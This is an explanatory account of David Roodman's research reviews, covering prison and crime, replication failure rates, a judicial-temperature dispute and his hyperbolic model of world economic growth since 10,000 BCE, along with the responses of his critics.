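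The threat of prison could reduce crime by deterring people. Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok had studied California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction brought 25 years to life. They compared people who had two strikes with people who had faced two such charges but had been convicted of a lesser offence on one of them. Those with two strikes, who had more to fear from another conviction, were arrested about 10% less often after release. When Roodman split the result by type of crime, the whole difference was in drug offences. He also found that the groups had different numbers of earlier offences, which could explain the gap without any deterrence. Tabarrok said he could argue with this but welcomed the project.

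A second deterrence study, by David Abrams, found that gun crime fell after states added prison time for offences involving guns. Roodman replaced its yearly figures with monthly reports from local police forces, which showed a smooth decline instead of a drop around each new law. He concluded that lengthening already long American sentences deters almost nobody.

The evidence was much stronger that imprisoning people prevents crimes they would otherwise commit outside prison. Crime rose in the month after a mass release of prisoners in Italy. In California, car theft rose after reforms in 2011 and 2014 reduced imprisonment, though violent crime changed much less.

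The effects after release were the hardest to judge. Ilyana Kuziemko's study of prisoners in Georgia suggested that longer stays prevent crime, because each month cut from a stay seemed to raise the chance of returning to prison within three years by three or four percentage points. Roodman thought this effect was too strong to be true and found another possible explanation, which he called parole bias. Suppose two identical people receive three-year sentences. Prisoner A serves all three years, while the parole board releases Prisoner B after two.

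| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner A | prison | prison | prison | free | free | free |
| Prisoner B | prison | prison | parole | free | free | |

The study follows each of them for three years after release, so it covers years 4 to 6 for A and years 3 to 5 for B. B spends the first of those years on parole and, unlike A, can be sent back to prison without a trial for missing an appointment or failing a drug test. Even if they behave identically, B is more likely to return to prison, which makes it look as if early release caused more crime. Roodman's tests were consistent with this explanation but could not confirm it, and he thought he might have overcorrected for the bias.

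Most of the modern American studies, especially those Roodman had rebuilt and still believed, found that more time in prison leads to more crime after release. He roughly estimated that this increase cancels out the crime prevented during the sentence, so that at current American levels, slightly more or less imprisonment has no net effect on crime. He did not mean that abolishing prisons would leave crime unchanged.

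This conclusion suited Open Philanthropy, which worried Holden Karnofsky, who ran it. At his prompting, Roodman also calculated costs and benefits from a devil's-advocate reading, in which longer sentences do deter crime and prison usually improves behaviour afterwards. He used the highest available estimates of the harm done by crime. On these assumptions, a year of imprisonment prevents about $92,000 worth of crime and costs about the same, mainly the expense of running the prison and $50,000 for the prisoner's lost liberty.

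The exact match is a coincidence, and it depends heavily on the $50,000. For anyone who thinks a convicted person's liberty should count for less, the benefits of prison exceed its costs on the devil's-advocate reading. Counting crime inside prisons would weaken the case for prison. Roodman gave it little weight because there were few data and he suspected that the readers he most wanted to persuade would not care about it.

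In his later review, *Prison And Crime*, Scott Alexander (2024) agrees with Roodman about deterrence but not about the net effect on crime, which Roodman put at zero. Alexander estimates that threatening an extra year in prison cuts crime by only about 1%, while holding someone for a year prevents about seven crimes, one of them violent. He thinks the harmful after-effects of prison can be significant for short sentences but are modest for long ones, too small to cancel the benefit. The two therefore disagree about what happens after release, where Roodman's evidence was weakest, so his figure of zero is best read as one defensible estimate.

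### Solar storms, schools and a judge's opinion

Roodman also reviewed the risk that a geomagnetic storm, caused by eruptions on the sun, could destroy power grids. He fitted a curve to the largest disturbances since 1957 and estimated the chance of a storm as big as the record 1859 storm at 0% to 4% per decade, well below the 12% the press had reported. He still recommended research on how such storms affect transformers, because the historical record is short and the possible damage is large.

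Because Open Philanthropy was interested in education, Roodman re-examined Esther Duflo's study of a school-building programme in 1970s Indonesia, which began as the first chapter of her doctoral thesis. Duflo estimated how much the new schools raised their pupils' later earnings. She compared children young enough to benefit with those just too old, in districts that gained many schools and in districts that gained few. Roodman went back to the original data and added surveys from later in the same people's lives. He ended up "pretty skeptical", though "not without some self-doubt". He accepted that a stricter standard of evidence will make any study of a programme that, like this one, was not a randomised trial look less convincing.

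EconPapers lists his comment on Indonesia, first issued in 2023, and others from 2023 to 2025 on an Indian education reform, fast internet and jobs in Africa, and childhood immunisation in India. The *American Journal of Health Economics* published the immunisation comment in 2025.

In May 2025 he took on a different kind of review, assessing on his own initiative a dispute between other researchers. Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian had reported in 2019 that American immigration judges grant asylum less often on hot days, with each extra 10°F lowering the chance by 1.075 percentage points. Holger Spamann then found several errors. They had averaged the weather over the wrong hours because they used Greenwich time, matched the court in Arlington, Virginia, to Arlington, Texas, and counted withdrawn applications as refusals. Correcting the errors removed most of the effect. When Spamann extended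 the data from 2000–04 to 1990–2019, the estimate changed sign, to +0.30 points.

Heyes and Saberian (2022), in *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"*, accepted many of the corrections but called their main results "qualitatively unchanged". That claim depended on newly excluding applicants from China, about a quarter of the sample, which brought the estimate back to −0.974. They argued that many Chinese applicants had more clear-cut cases because they came under a special law for people fleeing forced sterilisation or abortion.

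In *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, Roodman (2025) took this to mean that judges had less discretion in those cases, so the weather could influence them less. He tested the idea in two ways. If judges had little discretion, they should have decided Chinese cases similarly, but one judge never granted Chinese applicants asylum and another did so 90% of the time. Temperature should also have had little effect in those cases, but Heyes and Saberian's own method gave a strong effect in the opposite direction. Roodman sided with Spamann and concluded that the original finding came from "filtration", his term for the ways in which researchers and journals, knowingly or not, select striking results and leave out others.

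He tried to limit himself to the evidence that the two sides had put forward, but sometimes went beyond it. Heyes and Saberian had also found fewer grants of parole in California on hot days in 2012–15, and Roodman reran their analysis for 2016–19. The estimate shrank from −3.568 points to −0.421. This was useful evidence, but it also made him a participant in the debate, and he noted that he had not registered the test in advance. His verdict applies only to that debate, and two of the later studies he cites, from Texas and India, did find that judges are harsher in the heat.

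The case had looked confusing in the journal but proved easy to decide, and Roodman thought the journal's public archive of data and code had done more for accuracy than its peer review. In *Who cares when a research claim is found to be in error?* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman found Roodman's reasoning sensible, though he had not checked it. He argued that people who use research have good reason to care more about its accuracy than those who produce it do.

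### How often do studies fail?

In 2018 Roodman told Wiblin and Harris that after reconstructing a study for GiveWell or Open Philanthropy, he still believed it about half the time. He said he could usually get close to the published numbers, and that problems appeared only when he probed further. In 2025 he again said that about half of the studies failed, but he put more emphasis on bugs. He listed important bugs first among the reasons, followed by cases where more data removed the result or another explanation was compelling.

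Neither figure is an estimate for research as a whole, because the sample is small and consists mostly of non-randomised studies that mattered to a funder. Roodman also admits to a bias against anyone who reports a large, highly significant effect from such data. The failure rate also depends on what counts as failure. In the prison review, half of the eight rebuilt studies failed if failure means that he changed his mind about what they showed, but nearly all failed if a serious criticism is enough.

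Researchers have since taken up similar questions in larger projects. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) had teams of researchers recheck 110 recent articles from journals that require authors to share data and code. The teams reproduced 85% of the published results, and 72% of significant estimates stayed significant, in the same direction, when the teams made other reasonable choices. This is more encouraging than Roodman's figure of one half, but the teams spent an average of 13 working days on each article, while he may spend months. The more experienced teams also found a greater number of fragile results.

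Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, used AI agents to rebuild the data for 324 finance papers, try to reproduce each paper's main estimate, and re-estimate it under many combinations of defensible choices, such as which sample, controls and outcome to use. Among papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction, the agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates. On average, 25% of the combinations gave an effect in the published direction with a p-value below 0.10.

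The 25% is the average share of alternative analyses within a paper that support its claim, so it does not mean that three-quarters of the papers are wrong. Roodman's half is a share of studies, each of which one person judged as a whole. As Gao and Xiao point out, a real effect can lose significance when an alternative analysis adds noise, and 68% of the estimates kept the published sign. The 42% is more comparable to the first stage of Roodman's work, where he usually succeeded. But the agents found the original data or code for only 20 papers and sometimes had to use substitute data, so missing materials may explain some of their failures.

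AI agents can now do much of the rebuilding that took up most of Roodman's year on prisons. Roodman caught parole bias by asking how parole works. The agents, which work by varying the choices on a list, might have caught it too if the list had included new arrests as an alternative to returns to prison.

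## The model of world economic growth since 10,000 BCE

By August 2018 Roodman had submitted his latest replications to journals and moved on to Open Philanthropy's internal discussions about how to divide its money between preventing global catastrophes, helping poor households, improving animal welfare and other causes. Open Philanthropy was giving away about $200 million a year and might soon give much more. Roodman told Wiblin and Harris that he was thinking about moral philosophy more than he ever had. He expected to turn "pretty soon" to a critical review of AI safety, the effort to limit harm from artificial intelligence. He said his training in concrete empirical work would not help much.

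In June 2020, Roodman published a study of what 12,000 years of economic history imply about the coming century. It consists of a blog post, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), and a companion paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). A reasonable forecast from present conditions is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, as population growth slows and poorer countries finish catching up. Roodman wanted to test this "inside view" against an "outside view" based only on how growth has changed in the past.

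Roodman had three main predecessors. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to about 2,000 years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. In 1993 Michael Kremer, whose deworming experiment Roodman had examined for GiveWell, extended the population figures back a million years and linked them to a theory in which more people produce more ideas, and better technology supports more people. In 2000 Robin Hanson studied economic output instead of population. He described history as a series of eras, each with a steady growth rate far higher than the last, and suggested that in the next era output would double in a matter of days.

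### The data and the equation

Roodman used gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services produced in the world in a year, because he thought output was a better indicator of the capacity to innovate than population was. His series begins in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, based on 4 million people each living on $400 a year, an estimate of bare subsistence. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion, twice the level of 2000.

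Under exponential growth the percentage rate is constant, and so is the doubling time. In Roodman's series the doublings tend to come sooner as the economy gets bigger, a pattern known as superexponential or hyperbolic growth. The simplest equation for it is

dY/dt = a × Y^(1+B)

Here Y is GWP, dY/dt is its increase per year, a is a constant, and B measures how strongly size speeds up growth. Dividing both sides by Y gives the percentage growth rate, a × Y^B. If B is zero, the rate never changes. If B is anything above zero, the rate rises with output, and output reaches infinity at a finite date T. The growth rate at time t is then

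1 / (B × (T − t))

so it depends only on B and the number of years left. An economy 50 years from the infinity date grows twice as fast as it did with 100 years to go.

Roodman's fitted line ends in 2047. It puts GWP at $500 trillion ten years before that date and at $30.7 quadrillion one year before. Cutting the remaining time to a tenth therefore multiplies output by about 61. The equation makes this factor 10^(1/B), which gives a B of about 0.56. These figures are enough to work out the rest of the line:

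| Year | Years left to 2047 | Actual GWP (billion $) | GWP on the line (billion $) | Yearly growth on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 12,046 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.01% |
| 1 CE | 2,046 | 78 | 37 | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 1,047 | 120 | 120 | 0.2% |
| 1820 | 227 | 741 | 1,900 | 0.8% |
| 1960 | 87 | 8,407 | 10,000 | 2.1% |
| 2019 | 28 | 73,640 | 79,000 | 6.4% |

Output grew about 46,000-fold over this period, and the line is off by at most a factor of about two and a half at these dates. The agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations on a graph scaled to make the line straight.

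The line fits growth rates much less well than it fits the level of output. It implies that GWP grew by 6.4% in 2019, but Roodman's data show 2.9%. The data also show growth falling from 5.0% a year in the 1960s to about 3.6% in the 2010s, whereas the equation predicts rising growth, which the forecast of infinity depends on.

### Adding randomness

History has had shocks, such as the Black Death and the world wars, and a shock in one century affects where the next one starts. Kremer's method had allowed for random errors between one observation and the next, but not for the way each shock feeds into later growth. Roodman therefore wrote a stochastic version of the equation, one in which chance acts at every moment:

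dY = (a × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × Y^(1+B/2) dW

The first term is the growth already described. The second allows for steady losses, such as machines wearing out or people forgetting skills. The last adds a random push, dW, whose typical size depends on σ. Roodman chose the power of Y in the random term because it makes the equation solvable, and he acknowledged that this choice might misstate how random history has been.

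The solution is to replace Y with X = 1/Y^B, so that infinite output corresponds to X = 0. X follows a process that finance theorists had already studied, and the formulas for its probabilities were known. Those formulas let Roodman fit the model by maximum likelihood, the method behind his program cmp. In 10,000 simulated histories, his estimates of B varied less than half as much as those from Kremer's method.

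Roodman had hoped randomness would make an infinite economy possible without making it inevitable. But in the fitted model, where B is 0.55, the chance that output never explodes, starting from its 2019 level, is about 1 in 10^69. The median explosion date is 2047, plus or minus 16 years. That margin reflects how precisely the data determine the median, assuming the model is right.

The date also depends on which data go in.

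| Series starts | Data after 1950 | B | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Every year | 0.52 | 2060 |
| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every year | 0.43 | 2073 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 |

Roodman "mildly" preferred the last version. It leaves out the period before language, when innovation probably worked differently, and it keeps short-term swings in the annual figures from obscuring the long-term trend. But the annual figures also contain the most detailed evidence of steady recent growth, and using them moves the date back by 26 years.

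To check a different point, Roodman also ran the model on data ending in 2000, and the median date was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data therefore moved the date 16 years later. One would expect a shift like this if growth had become roughly exponential.

Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to data up to a given date and simulating what might come next. Actual GWP in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the paths simulated from 1700, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. Growth was thus faster than the model predicted in the 19th century, and it has recently been slower, since 1990 according to the post and from 1960 in the paper. If the model were right, the percentiles of the actual values would scatter evenly between 0 and 100, without long runs of high or low results. Roodman concluded that the industrial revolution did break with the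 past, and he considered it a strength of the model that its failures could be measured within it.

### Why investment in technology causes acceleration

The equation has a basis in theory as well as fitting the data, because it is a special case of a standard economic model. In Robert Solow's model from the 1950s, an economy combines labour, capital and technology to produce output, and reinvests part of that output in capital. Solow assumed, without explaining why, that labour and technology grow at fixed rates, and his result that the whole economy grows steadily follows from that assumption.

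Roodman asked what happens if people can invest in technology too. Technology differs from other inputs because many people can use the same idea at once. He illustrated the effect with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output.

Over a generation, the economy invests enough to raise each input from one unit to two. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, since it is like building a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology doubles what each copy produces, so output rises from 1 to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest and adds four units to each input, raising it from 2 to 6. Each input has tripled, so output rises by a factor of 3 × 3, from 4 to 36. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have only doubled each generation, from 1 to 2 to 4.

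The acceleration can continue even as new ideas become harder to find, because a richer economy can spend more looking for them. A parameter in the paper measures how much each advance helps or, if negative, hinders the next. Roodman estimated it at about −3 from American data for 1930 to 2015. In his example economy, the tendency to explode disappears only if the parameter is below −9.

Solow once joked that it is one thing to predict that a quantity will eventually pass any bound, and another to predict that it will do so "before Christmas". Roodman answered that infinities show where a model stops being accurate. For example, innovations take time to spread, and such delays are enough to prevent infinite output, though output could still become enormous.

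Roodman also added natural resources to the model. They start out plentiful and slowly replenish themselves, but production uses them up. At first the growth of these resources speeds up the economy and brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. Then the explosion exhausts them, and output falls to almost nothing. Roodman wanted to show that accelerating growth need not end in infinity, so the infinities are not a good reason to reject every model of this kind. He did not offer the result as a forecast, since the model keeps its rates of investment and depletion fixed, while real people would react to a shortage.

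### What Roodman concluded

Roodman took the model's projection of an infinite economy in 2047 as evidence that the human economy is unstable, not as a forecast. He thought the range of possible futures was wide, from an explosion larger than the industrial revolution to a collapse. If the long-run pattern continues, he wrote, another explosion will come, "the most plausible channel being AI". He pointed out that computers' basic operations are a million times faster than the brain's and that researchers were getting better at making machines work like brains. But he also mentioned an "AI dystopia" as one way growth could destroy itself, and said he did not know whether most technological progress lay in the past or the future.

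For a funder, the model supports spending on unlikely but extreme outcomes. It provides little evidence about when advanced AI will arrive, because neither its equation nor its data include AI.

### Is the acceleration real?

Ben Garfinkel, who had commented on drafts of Roodman's paper, challenged the historical pattern itself in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. Everyone agrees that growth is faster now than in ancient times, but the hyperbolic model also requires growth to have been speeding up for thousands of years before the industrial revolution. Garfinkel thought the data were too poor to show this, and that the industrial revolution was more likely a shift to a different growth regime.

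The early figures are weak. Most of the ancient population estimates are from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For most dates before 1500, Roodman filled in income per person by assuming that it rose in step with population. He gave ancient observations less weight and tested how errors in them would affect the results. When he shrank the earliest figures to about a third of their size, and later ones by less, the median date moved only to 2050, and enlarging them in the same way moved it to 2043. But this test changes the whole series smoothly, so it cannot show whether growth between 5000 BCE and 1700 accelerated or came in bursts.

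In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, as Kremer had found for population, when any B above zero leads to infinity. Garfinkel accepted the point. Roodman also argued that growth in bursts would not rule out another burst, and that Hanson's version of history implies an even faster one. On the main issue, he conceded that it was "quite plausible" that growth accelerates in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past. He added that, with such bad data, advanced mathematics did not obviously give more insight than informal argument.

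Newer work on population partly supports each side. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko reports that population at first grew exponentially, at a rate equivalent to doubling about every 1,400 years. Growth then gradually became superexponential and accelerated further around 1700.

Holden Karnofsky was also cautious, though he had relied on the accelerating pattern in a series of essays arguing that this century could be the most important in history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, he described the past data as a reasonable but ambiguous fit to that pattern.

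### Does more output still bring more people?

Tom Davidson, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, raised an objection that would apply even if the ancient data were perfect. In Roodman's theory, growth accelerates through a loop in which more output supports more people, who have more ideas, which raise output again. Davidson argued that this loop has been broken since about 1880, because families in richer countries have had fewer children, and that a different kind of model therefore explains recent history better. In that model, each improvement in technology takes more research than the one before, so a steadily growing number of researchers produces steady growth, and growth slows when population levels off.

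Roodman partly answers this in his paper, noting that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept growing at a roughly constant rate. Population growth alone therefore does not explain the steady rate. But the number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a long time, as more people go into research. Davidson accepted that a model with constant population can still explode, but only under more extreme assumptions, which are hard to reconcile with the last hundred years.

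Davidson also showed how much the forecast depends on the model's overestimate of current growth. The model's median forecast for growth in 2020 was 7%, and it predicted that growth would first reach 30% in 2043. When he started the model from the recent world average of 3.5%, that date moved to about 2075. Starting from 2%, which is closer to growth in the richest countries, moved it to 2110 or later. He warned that these adjustments might go too far if recent growth had been unusually slow.

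Davidson thought that advanced AI could restore the loop. If machines can do research, more output pays for more machines, which produce more ideas, and growth no longer depends on how many children people have. Roodman's model would then become relevant again, though the old loop's speed is a poor guide to the new one's. In debates about AI, the model is most useful for describing what could happen once machines can replace researchers, but it cannot predict when they will.

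### The model since 2020

Von Foerster's date, 13 November 2026, has passed. The population scientist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) adds that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep population in check.

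The formula closely fit two thousand years of data, but the forecast still failed because the number of children people wanted changed. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the formula worked until the 1990s but had population doubling every five years by 2016. Roodman noted in his post that population growth had in fact peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fallen by half.

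Roodman's technical paper appeared on a public preprint server in May 2026, still dated June 2020, and EconPapers lists it as a working paper. Its data stop in 2019. World output shrank in 2020 because of the pandemic, rebounded in 2021, and then grew 3% to 4% a year through 2025. On the model's path to 2047, growth in 2026 would be about 8.5%.
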